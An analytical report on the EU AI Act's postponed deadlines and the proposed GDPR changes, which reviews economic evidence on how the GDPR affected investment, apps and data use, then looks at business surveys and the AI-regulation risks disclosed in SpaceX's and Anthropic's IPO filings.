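| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content: systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content: newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
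| Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The marking rule requires providers of generative AI to label their output in a form that software can detect. It affects frontier developers more directly than most of the high-risk rules do, since nearly all these developers offer products that generate text or images. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for existing systems. Lawmakers cut it to four months, which left any developer that had counted on the proposal with two months less than it expected. The Council's page lists the grace period as three months, but with the same end date, 2 December 2026.

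The postponement delays compliance for some high-risk systems by much more than 16 months. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly, and this cut-off moves with the start date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk rules, whereas under the old dates it would have had to comply from its first day. Under the recitals, if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

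The exemption is less useful for AI software than for a product such as a lift, because developers change software often. If a provider replaces the language model inside its hiring tool every six months, one of those changes may well count as significant. A provider that wants to keep the exemption might therefore use an old model for longer than it otherwise would, which fits poorly with the law's safety purpose.

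### What else lawmakers changed

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the sexual-image ban, so developers of image models could not have learned of this duty from it. Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal over images from Grok, xAI's chatbot. It took effect less than seven months after the deal and just over a year after the proposal.

The ban covers apps built solely to undress people in photographs, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures out of them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Possible safeguards listed in the recitals include filters, refusal training and abuse detection, which are judged against the state of the art. A developer with good safeguards probably falls outside the ban, but it can't know exactly how good they must be.

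Companies that lobbied for a later date also got a new prohibition, because once lawmakers reopen a law to change a date, they can change anything else in it.

Other changes put the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems that run on a GPAI model from the same corporate group, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. If OpenAI sold a high-risk product built on one of its own models, it would usually deal with one regulator in Brussels instead of authorities in 27 countries. That makes enforcement easier to predict if the office has enough staff. The Commission estimated that the office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks and could fill only 15 of them by moving existing staff.

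Under the amended law, a developer whose system another company turns into a high-risk product must supply technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, and can now be fined if it does not. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have to decide before December 2027 whether customers in areas such as hiring and education are worth the extra work.

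Manufacturers of products covered by Annex I got a later deadline, but they are less certain which requirements they will have to meet. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because other product laws already provide equal protection. Until then, the maker of an AI-based medical device can't be sure which requirements will apply in full. Machinery leaves the main high-risk regime. The Commission will instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

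### Was the postponement justified?

The best argument for delay is that some companies could not have complied in time whatever they spent. Certain high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent body, and if no country has designated such a body, the provider cannot lawfully sell its system. But this applies mainly to safety-related AI in Annex I products and, among the Annex III uses, to biometric systems such as facial recognition. Providers of hiring software check their own compliance, so they could have complied by August 2026, though it would have been expensive and the requirements were unclear.

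Lawmakers also argued more broadly in the recitals that keeping the date would have raised costs by more than was justified. This is plausible too, because without standards each company would have had to interpret terms such as "appropriate" accuracy for itself, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. Keeping the date would also have led to little enforcement, since the national authorities barely existed.

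Most of the harm from the delay falls on the people on whom companies and governments use these systems. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027 will not have the protection that lawmakers promised in 2024. General anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but discrimination is harder to prove when the provider has had no duty to test its system or keep records.

Companies that prepared on time also have reason to complain, though their losses vary. The Omnibus kept the core requirements for Annex III systems, such as risk management and human oversight, so a hiring-software company that prepared for August 2026 can still use most of that work. But it pays to run its compliance system for 16 months while rivals do without one, and the rivals can launch exempt products in the meantime. A manufacturer may have lost more, because the Omnibus also narrowed the definition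 of a safety component. Any money it spent on compliance for a feature that only makes its product more convenient may have been unnecessary.

The postponement may also encourage companies to ask for another, because the Commission proposed this one within five months of publicly refusing a delay. The chief executives asked for two years and got 16 months for Annex III, 12 months for Annex I and no delay for the GPAI rules. These results give companies a good reason to press hardest for more time where the supporting documents are late.

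Whether the December date holds depends largely on the remaining standards. The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027. If CEN and CENELEC are far behind by then, the Commission will probably have to renew the request, which would be an early sign that the date might move again. If another postponement took as long as the first Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by about the end of March 2027 to move the date in time. Lawmakers can act faster, as they did on sustainability reporting, so if the Commission proposes nothing that spring, the December date will be more likely to hold but could still change.

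### The proposal to reopen the GDPR

The second proposal of 19 November 2025 would change the GDPR, among other laws. Its most important clauses for frontier developers concern training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the internet, much of which contains personal data, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for using that data.

One clause would confirm that a company can rely on its "legitimate interests" to develop and run AI, unless the interests of the people whose data it uses outweigh its own or another law requires consent. The company would have to limit the data it uses, tell people about it and let them object without giving a reason. European data protection authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training in some cases, so the clause would mostly make an existing option more secure.

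Another clause covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A developer can hardly remove all of it from billions of web pages, so the proposal would allow what remains if the developer has tried to keep sensitive data out and deletes what it finds. Where deletion would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the model from revealing the data. This would be a bigger change than the first clause, because current law offers few grounds for using such data in general training. The Digital Omnibus on AI, already in force, allows companies to use sensitive data only to detect and correct bias, and only where strictly necessary.

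The GDPR proposal has moved much more slowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it was still going through the legislative process separately when the Council approved the AI amendments in late June 2026. There is no approaching deadline to force an agreement, and the proposal reopens a law that took more than four years to negotiate. Even if it moved as fast as the DMA, the fastest of the major digital laws, the institutions would not sign it until August 2027. A developer planning a training run for early 2027 should assume that the current GDPR will apply.

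## Statistical studies of regulation, uncertainty and investment

The GDPR gave companies just over two years' notice, from its adoption in April 2016 to its application in May 2018. The law's effects should begin to show in 2016 or 2017 if companies used that time to spread out the work, but little should change before 2018 if they put it off. Several groups of economists have data covering both dates, and their studies come closest to testing the effect of a long, announced lead time.

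Most of these studies compare Europe with the United States, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose EU start-ups closed 100 deals a month before a law and 90 after it, while American start-ups went from 100 to 110. The method assumes that EU deals would also have risen to 110 without the law, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 18%, from 110 to 90. This removes the effects of anything that affected both regions equally, such as a worldwide boom, but not the effects of other events that happened in only one region at the same time.

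### Venture investment

The best-known results come from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), in which the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR began to apply, EU technology start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The economists found a similar drop when they compared the EU with countries such as Canada, India and Israel.

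The effects were much smaller between the law's adoption and its application. Deals for consumer-facing start-ups fell significantly in that period, but deals for start-ups that sell to businesses fell only once the law applied.

The same economists, with Mario Leccese, then studied which investors had pulled back, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*). After May 2018, the number of American-led deals in EU start-ups fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the money invested in them fell by 13%. Deals led by European investors fell less, and that estimate is only weakly significant. The economists found no significant effect on any group of investors between adoption and application. The drop in deals involving Americans reached 26% in the first ten months after application and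 had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019.

It is odd that these investors waited until 2018 to pull back. An American fund that bought into a Berlin start-up in 2017 would normally hold its shares for years, so it would bear most of the costs of the GDPR. If it had understood those costs, it should have pulled back in 2016. Jia and colleagues point out that many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the date of application, and that small start-ups depended on those choices. Investors therefore knew the date two years ahead but learned much of what compliance would involve only in the last few weeks. They may also not have been following the law closely.

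The result may instead reflect other events around 2018. The United States cut its corporate tax rate sharply that January, which made American companies more attractive to investors. The researchers also count British start-ups as European, and investors in Britain were worried about Brexit in 2018 and 2019.

Using American deals as the comparison group can also overstate Europe's losses. If an American fund moves a deal from Paris to Boston, the European count falls and the American count rises, so the method counts the deal twice. In the example above, if ten deals moved across the Atlantic, Europe would lose 10% of its deals, but the method would report a loss of 18%. Some deals may have moved this way. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors' monthly deals at home rising from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the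 GDPR, while their deals in the EU fell from about 80 to 50.

In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) deal with some of these objections by comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that depend on it less, in both regions. Brexit or an American tax cut should affect both kinds of industry, so the comparison mostly removes its effect. They still found a 19.2% relative decline in European deals with American but no European investors. This is probably the most reliable of the venture estimates, although a tax cut that favoured data-heavy firms could still distort it.

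The effect on the amount invested is much less certain than the effect on the number of deals. Jia and colleagues estimate that the EU lost $1.58 billion of American investment a year, but their margin of error ranges from a loss of about zero to $3 billion. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found 22% fewer deals with foreign investors and 42% less money per deal. Together, those figures imply that foreign investment fell by more than half, far more than the 13% in the 2025 version.

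### Apps

The study of apps has the most dramatic numbers but the weakest comparison. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until the autumn of 2017, compared with 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR began to apply. The store lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps fell by 47%. Many of the apps that were never released would have become popular, since the number reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

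Janßen and colleagues expected the law to affect app exits and entries at different times. Developers have no reason to remove an existing app before compliance is due, but they will consider the future cost when deciding whether to build a new one, so new apps should become rarer before the law applies. The raw counts fit this prediction. About 200,000 new apps a quarter appeared in each of the Google and Apple stores until mid-2017, after which the number declined as the date approached and had halved by late 2018. However, their regression shows entry as roughly flat until the law applied, so the evidence for an early effect is mixed.

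The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group, because the GDPR applies to developers anywhere with users in the EU. They found that 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. They take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers worldwide, but another cause that removed apps everywhere would produce the same pattern.

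A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests it was a change in Google's own policy. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and then carried out the first large purge of outdated apps in its store's ten-year history. On one day, well before the GDPR applied, the number of apps fell by more than 116,000. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar collapse even though the GDPR covered it too.

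Some of Janßen and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations. The apps that disappeared had received few updates, which could mean that their developers didn't want to pay for compliance or that Google was removing neglected apps. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear, but Google was also removing apps without privacy policies. The loss of a third of the store's apps is therefore poor evidence of the GDPR's effect. The fall in new apps is better evidence because it also happened in Apple's store, but without a comparison group of apps outside the law's reach, it is hard to say how much of the fall the GDPR caused.

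### Data and computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a much better comparison. It uses records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of American firms, matched by industry and by cloud use before the law. The main sample runs from July 2015 to March 2020, so it ends before the pandemic could distort it much.

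In the first year after the GDPR applied, EU firms stored about 13% less data than a comparison with American firms would predict, and in the second year about 26% less. They also used about 8% less computing than predicted in the first year and about 15% less in the second. Because these figures are relative, EU firms may just have collected new data more slowly, without deleting any.

Before May 2018, storage at EU and American firms followed almost the same path. EU firms' storage then fell gradually for two years, so they spread out their adjustment after the deadline rather than before it. One reason may be that firms complied late. The researchers cite a survey in which only 10% of firms expected to be ready before the law applied.

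The GDPR raised firms' costs by less than their change in behaviour suggests. The researchers calculate from firms' reactions that it made using data 22% more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by about 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. The increases were smaller for larger firms and for firms that use a lot of computing relative to data. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, and any innovation that didn't happen.

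The main weakness is the sample, which covers only established customers of one provider that each used data centres on only one side of the Atlantic. The study therefore can't detect whether multinationals moved data or whole operations out of the EU. The researchers did check whether firms were switching to other cloud providers, and found similar results among firms that used only this one.

### Did two years' notice help?

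| What researchers measured | April 2016 to May 2018 | After May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture deals in EU start-ups | Little change overall; some decline for consumer-facing start-ups | Large fall, which later shrank |
| New apps | Falling from mid-2017 in the raw counts | About half the earlier rate |
| Data stored by EU firms | No clear change | 13% lower in the first year, 26% in the second |

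The early decline in consumer-facing deals and new apps suggests that some people planned ahead, but the notice period seems mostly to have postponed the adjustment.

Companies may still have used the two years to prepare. A firm could legally use its data under the old rules until 24 May 2018, so even if its lawyers had finished their work in 2017, it had no reason to give up useful data a year early. We also can't tell from storage records whether it had redesigned its databases or trained its staff. Venture investment is a fairer test because the investment outlasts the notice period, and the response there was also late.

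### Separating uncertainty from the rules themselves

It is hard to tell from these studies how much of the damage came from the cost of complying with the GDPR and how much from uncertainty about what it required. Uncertainty should fade as investors see how authorities apply the law, while the cost of compliance should mostly remain. Venture deals with American investors were at first down by as much as 26%, and later by about 15%, so perhaps two-fifths of the fall was temporary. But investors also adapted in other ways, such as joining deals led by a European investor, so two-fifths is only a rough upper estimate of the share caused by uncertainty.

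Other economists have tried to measure uncertainty directly. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index from newspapers. For the United States, they searched ten large papers for articles containing at least one word from each of three groups: "economy" or "economic", "uncertainty" or "uncertain", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "deficit". The index for month *t* is

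$$\text{Index}_t = \frac{100}{M} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_{it}}{\sigma_i}$$

where $x_{it}$ is the share of newspaper *i*'s articles that match, $\sigma_i$ is how much that share normally varies, *n* is the number of newspapers, and *M* sets the average over a base period to 100. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ stops one excitable newspaper from dominating. The European version uses two papers each from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

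Baker, Bloom and Davis had people read some 12,000 articles to check the computer's selection of articles, and the two methods gave similar results. They found that higher uncertainty goes together with lower investment and employment in industries that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence and health care. In the American economy as a whole, a rise in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005-06 and 2011-12 tends to come before a fall of about 6% in investment. They do not call this an effect, because newspapers also write more about uncertainty when a recession is coming.

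The index would be a poor guide to the AI Act. It measures how much newspapers write about uncertainty, so a technical question such as which models count as "legacy" would barely affect it, even if the question mattered a great deal to five companies. An article reporting that lawmakers had ended the uncertainty over AI rules could raise the index. A single number for the whole economy also can't show whether companies are unsure about a rule's date, content or enforcement.

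Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used the same index in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), with data on American listed companies from 1987 to 2013. When the index doubled, companies' quarterly investment rate fell by about 8.7% of its average. The American and Canadian economies tend to have downturns at the same time, so to account for recessions, they removed the part of American policy uncertainty that moved with Canada's, and the relationship remained.

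Their most useful result is that investment fell more at companies whose assets are hard to resell, as the theory of the option value of waiting predicts. A general slump in confidence would not obviously produce that pattern. If the result carries over to AI, policy uncertainty should affect data centres more than product launches, but only when the policy could make a data centre unprofitable.

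*The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Kira Fabrizio, 2013) examines American states that required electricity companies to get part of their power from renewable sources. Such a rule should encourage companies to build wind and solar plants. Investment rose significantly less in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a reform of their electricity markets, apparently because companies there doubted that the new rule would last. However, only a few states had repealed such a reform, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how much voters cared about energy prices.

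The AI Act's high-risk rules have a similar history now that they have been postponed, but they affect a different kind of investment. A renewable energy rule creates demand for wind farms, so doubts about the rule reduce investment in them. The AI Act creates demand for compliance, including audits, testing tools, record-keeping, and specialists who know the standards, so Fabrizio's result suggests that companies will spend less on preparing for December 2027. It gives no reason to expect less spending on AI itself, and some developers might invest more if they think strict rules have become less likely.

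### Very little on the AI Act itself

There is little statistical evidence on the AI Act so far. In healthcare, approvals of AI-based medical devices and patent filings did not change significantly after the EU announced the Act. This is a weak test, since the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices are not due to apply until August 2028.

Researchers are starting to apply the methods of the GDPR studies to the AI Act, but they have limited material to work with. In a thesis at Central European University, Alexandra Ion (2025) compares how businesses adopted AI in France, which is subject to the Act, and in the United Kingdom, which has taken a more hands-off approach. Because the thesis compares only two countries, it can't separate the Act's effects from those of other differences between them, such as Brexit or President Macron's support for French AI companies. When Ion finished the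 thesis in June 2025, only the Act's bans and a few general provisions had begun to apply.

Anyone studying the Act faces similar problems. The GPAI duties are less than a year and a half old, and the main high-risk rules haven't started. There is also no obvious "before" period, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, just as venture investment in AI began to rise sharply. Much of that money went to a handful of American companies, so a simple comparison of EU and US funding since 2022 would mostly measure where those companies are based.

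Share prices are not a reliable way around this, even though they react to news within minutes. Negotiators reached the political deal on a Friday night in December 2023, so Monday's prices should have reflected it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were private companies, and the stakes were too small to show up clearly in the share prices of listed ones. Meta had revenue of about $135 billion in 2023 and was worth roughly $850 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of its revenue, would have been about $4 billion, or half a percent of its value, which is less than its share price often moves in an ordinary day. A researcher could therefore find no reaction even if investors had been certain that Meta would pay that fine.

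Without direct evidence, some writers extrapolate from the GDPR. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish think tank Funcas expects the AI Act to affect investment in the near term because the GDPR reduced American investors' deals by 13%. That figure is actually the fall in the amount of money, while the number of deals that Americans led fell by 21%. Funcas still thinks the near-term costs are worthwhile because they help reduce dependence on American technology, provided that the EU also reforms its capital markets.

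Extrapolating from the GDPR to the AI Act is unreliable in any case. The GDPR applies to almost every company with customers or employees in the EU, while the AI Act leaves most AI systems unregulated, so its average effect on start-ups should be smaller. For a start-up that sells hiring software, though, the AI Act could easily be the more expensive law. Jia, Jin and Wagman warned that their results are difficult to generalise even to California's privacy law, which covers similar subjects.

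### Capital markets and energy prices

Europe's funding gap with the United States is older than the GDPR, and defenders of EU regulation often argue that it has other causes. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) puts venture investment in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, at about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States, or six times as much. Jia and colleagues report that since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU 11, and that EU funds have raised $794 billion less than American ones, or around $70 billion a year. They estimate that the GDPR reduced American investment in the EU by about 2% of that annual gap.

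Capital has become more important as AI has grown more expensive. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that AI companies receive almost half of the world's venture funding, and recommends strengthening Europe's capital base. Energy matters more for data centres than for start-ups. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

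This argument works well against anyone who blames regulation for the whole gap, but it is much weaker against the GDPR studies, which measured how the gap changed around May 2018 rather than why it exists. Europe had few large venture funds both before and after that date, so the shortage can't explain a sudden drop in deals. European energy prices surged in 2021 and 2022, after the data end. Explaining the drop without the GDPR requires a cause that appeared in 2018 and affected data-heavy European start-ups more than others.

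The two causes can also make each other worse. Because Europe has few large funds of its own, its start-ups depend on American investors, who pulled back most. The same law would probably have done less harm in a region with plenty of local capital.

### What carries over to frontier developers

Hardly any of the companies in these samples resemble OpenAI or Google. The average venture deal in an EU start-up was worth $8.7 million, and half of the deals were worth less than $1 million. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one round in 2025, more than 200 times the average. Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals.

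Researchers also can't repeat the analysis with frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Suppose six developers each launch two major models a year in Europe. A law that cut launches by 20% would reduce the total from 12 to about 10. The total could easily change by three or four from one year to the next by chance, so researchers couldn't detect even a fairly large effect. They have to study individual decisions instead, looking at what each company said and did when a rule changed.

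Frontier developers' size probably makes compliance easier. In the cloud study, the GDPR raised costs least for large firms and for firms that use a lot of computing relative to data, and frontier developers are extreme cases of both. They can also afford lawyers to follow a draft law for years. But small start-ups don't have the AI Act's systemic-risk duties.

The results on foreign investors matter more for Mistral and younger European companies that also want to develop frontier AI than for the American developers, which raise their money at home. A European start-up seeking its first American investor resembles the companies that the GDPR affected most.

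Of the findings on the GDPR, those about timing may apply best to the AI Act. Most of the measurable change came once the GDPR applied, and some of it took two more years. The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began only in August 2026. If developers and investors respond to the AI Act as they did to the GDPR, funding and launch data from 2024 and 2025 will show little effect, even if the Act eventually has a large one.

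## What companies say: surveys and filings to investors

There are too few frontier developers to study with the statistical methods economists used on the GDPR, but companies also describe their own problems in surveys and filings to investors. The surveys mostly cover firms that buy AI, whose doubts affect how much a developer can sell in Europe. Developers that want to sell shares to the public must disclose their risks in these filings, and investors can sue them if the disclosures are misleading.

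### The European Investment Bank's survey

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending bank, surveys firms about investment every year. The 2025 survey covered about 13,000 firms across all the member states, plus a sample in the United States. According to the EIB, the polling company Ipsos planned to interview around 14,300 firms by telephone for the 2026 survey, this time including the Western Balkans. The member states own the bank, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate complaints about EU rules.

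According to EIB (2025), uncertainty, a shortage of skilled workers and energy costs continue to hold EU firms back. EU Neighbours' *EIB investment survey 2025* reports that more firms expected the political and regulatory environment to get worse over the next 12 months than to get better. Firms were also pessimistic about the economy as a whole, but roughly evenly split between optimism and pessimism about their own sector.

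Firms in the survey rate each item on a list as a major obstacle to investment, a minor one or none. Business regulation and "uncertainty about the future" are separate items, which helps, but the second could cover almost any kind of uncertainty. In 2025 much of it was probably about trade. According to the bank's summary, firms found it difficult to plan because they were trying to work out the effects of US tariffs and geopolitical change.

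The same summary describes investment as remarkably resilient so far. But *Tariffs, weak demand and climate confusion drag EU business investment rate* (Dell'Anna, 2026) later reported that the rate fell to 21.8% in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2015. Firms blamed uncertain regulation among other things, but the headline suggests that digital law was not their main complaint.

The EIB survey is good evidence that European firms feel uncertain but poor evidence of the reasons, because a steel company worried about tariffs and a software company worried about the AI Act can give the same answer.

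### Eurostat's question about legal consequences

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least 10 employees every year about their use of technology. It asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why they don't. One possible answer is that the legal consequences are unclear. This could refer to the AI Act, but also to copyright or to who pays for damage caused by an AI system.

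The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI) took the figures for both years from Eurostat's database. The last column below shows the 2025 figures multiplied by 11.1%, the share of all EU firms that had considered using AI but did not use it.

| Reason for not using AI | 2024, firms that had considered it | 2025, firms that had considered it | 2025, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% | 7.8% |
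| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Data protection and privacy concerns | 48.8% | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful for the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The share of firms that cite unclear law as a reason for not adopting AI depends on which firms are counted. It is more than half among firms that considered AI and didn't adopt it, but about 6% among all European firms, mainly because most of them either use AI already or have never considered it. Euronews puts the share of all firms at 7.5%, based on an analysis by the website EUTechLoop. The difference may come from how the website averaged the national results.

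The share of all firms that cite unclear law is also misleading for comparing countries. In Bulgaria, only 4.9% of firms had considered AI without using it, and about half of those cited unclear law. That is about 2.5% of all Bulgarian firms, less than half the EU figure. The share is low because fewer Bulgarian firms have got far enough with AI to worry about the law, and it doesn't show that the law is clearer there. Finnish firms, by contrast, are among the most likely to complain about missing data and incompatible systems, yet 37.8% of them use AI, the second-highest share in the EU.

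The share citing unclear law is also hard to compare over time, because firms leave the group when they adopt AI, and many did. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) puts use at 8.1% of firms in 2023 and 20% in 2025. The share rose by only about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025, but this is weak evidence that the AI Act and the guidance on it made little difference.

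Suppose 100 firms are considering AI and 50 of them have legal doubts. Good guidance settles the doubts of 20, which then adopt AI, and 20 firms without doubts adopt it as well. Of the 60 firms left, 30 still have doubts. That is 50%, the same share as before, so the survey would show no change even though the guidance helped 20 firms.

Privacy concerns rose by almost four points, although the GDPR had hardly changed since 2018. One explanation is that firms now want to give AI tools more sensitive data than before. A law can become less clear to the people who must follow it when they start doing something new, even if its text doesn't change.

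### Is it cost or uncertainty?

Eurostat's question is at least about uncertainty, while the EIB's item on regulation is mostly about burden. Many public complaints mix the two. For example, the chief executives who asked the EU to "stop the clock" in July 2025 called its rules unclear and overlapping. Lack of clarity is a predictability problem, but overlap would burden companies even if every rule were clear.

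Survey respondents may not make this distinction either. An unclear law is a more respectable reason for doing nothing than not wanting to pay for compliance, and a manager who has never read the law can honestly say it is unclear.

A better survey question would keep the rules the same but remove the uncertainty about them. For example, a survey could ask a firm considering a hiring tool, "If the authorities confirmed tomorrow that all the high-risk rules will apply to you from December 2027, would you buy it?" If the firm says yes, uncertainty was holding it back; otherwise, the obstacle was the rules themselves or something else. Neither the EIB nor Eurostat asks a question like this or asks about the AI Act by name.

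Even if all these firms were sincere, legal doubt wouldn't explain most of Europe's slow adoption of AI. Eurostat's figures show that a lack of expertise is a much more common barrier. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* says the AI Act has had some effect on company boards, but puts more weight on scarce skills and capital. It cites OECD figures showing that firms in the United States received roughly three-quarters of the world's AI venture capital in 2025.

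These surveys are most useful to a frontier developer as a rough upper limit on how much clearer law could increase AI adoption. If every firm that cited unclear law had adopted AI once the law became clear, use would have risen from 20% of firms to about 26%. The real gain would be much smaller, because firms can give several reasons for not using AI and most of them also lack the skills. The figure excludes large customers that already use AI but keep it away from sensitive work for legal reasons. These customers might be worth more to a developer than thousands of small firms.

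### What companies must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, includes a section on risks. Investors who lose money can sue if the statement contained an important falsehood or omission. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

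This liability makes companies careful about facts, but it also makes them list every risk they can think of, because omitting a warning could cost them billions and adding an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. We therefore learn very little from the fact that a company mentions the AI Act. We learn more from how specific the warning is and whether it concerns something that has already happened. A company that describes a past event as a mere possibility may be misleading investors, so its lawyers have a strong reason to get passages about past events right.

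### SpaceX on the AI Act

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and published a prospectus later that year. The prospectus's risk factor on the regulation of AI and the social network X runs to more than two pages. It mentions the AI Act once, in brackets, as an example of new AI laws, alongside laws from California and New York.

SpaceX says such laws could raise costs for the company and its customers, "delay or halt deployment of new systems", and force it to change or drop some features. It mentions "less constrained modes" of its chatbot Grok in particular. It also warns that many of these laws may change and that countries may interpret them inconsistently. These warnings cover both cost and uncertainty, but they are so general that they would fit almost any law in any country.

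The passage on the GDPR is much more concrete. In February 2026 the Irish data protection authority opened a large-scale inquiry into whether SpaceX's AI business had complied with that law in Grok's use of personal data from people in the EU, including children. SpaceX also reports investigations in the United States and elsewhere into claims that people used its AI products to make sexual images without consent. The most specific European problem it reports therefore comes from the enforcement of a law that had applied for almost eight years, rather than from the date or content of a new one.

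The risk factor contains no dates for the AI Act, although the Commission's power to fine xAI was due to begin on 2 August 2026. SpaceX gives dates for other official decisions. It expected the remaining US approvals for its new satellite phone service in the second or third quarter of 2026, and expects a large purchase of radio spectrum to close in November 2027.

The likely reason is that SpaceX can't offer the phone service until it gets those approvals, while the AI Act doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. A new duty under the Act adds work and the risk of a fine, but the product can stay on sale unless the Commission restricts it. If SpaceX's lawyers thought about the Act's timetable at all, they probably saw no single date on which the company's prospects would change.

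SpaceX lists computing power as a separate risk factor. It buys its AI chips order by order, without long-term contracts with its direct suppliers. It relies heavily on natural gas to power its data centres, and it warns about shortages of electricity and water. Opponents have sued over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that the turbines ran without the required permits. SpaceX says it has since obtained the permits, but warns that a court order against the turbines would harm its AI business. American environmental law is therefore the regulation that most directly threatens its computing supply.

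The US government is also a customer of SpaceX. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025 and can end contracts early. But much of this revenue comes from rockets and satellites, so the prospectus is a poor guide to how xAI alone would rank its risks.

### Anthropic and Washington

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Some are highly unusual for such a filing, such as the warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

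When reports about the filing discuss government, they focus on Washington. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had declined to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic. In September appeals judges ruled for the government in a split decision, and the company is now seeking a rehearing before all of that court's judges.

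Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation no matter how the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports similar warnings of lost revenue and disruption.

In June 2026, the US government intervened against Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026), expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. He thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions to a similar order. These are one analyst's guesses, including one about a competitor, but they describe regulation that could change within weeks. The AI Act's timetable has changed once, but it is slow enough that nobody would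 need to forecast it in hours.

Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that its own position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is an unusual worry about enforcement, because a company can't reduce the risk by reading the law more carefully.

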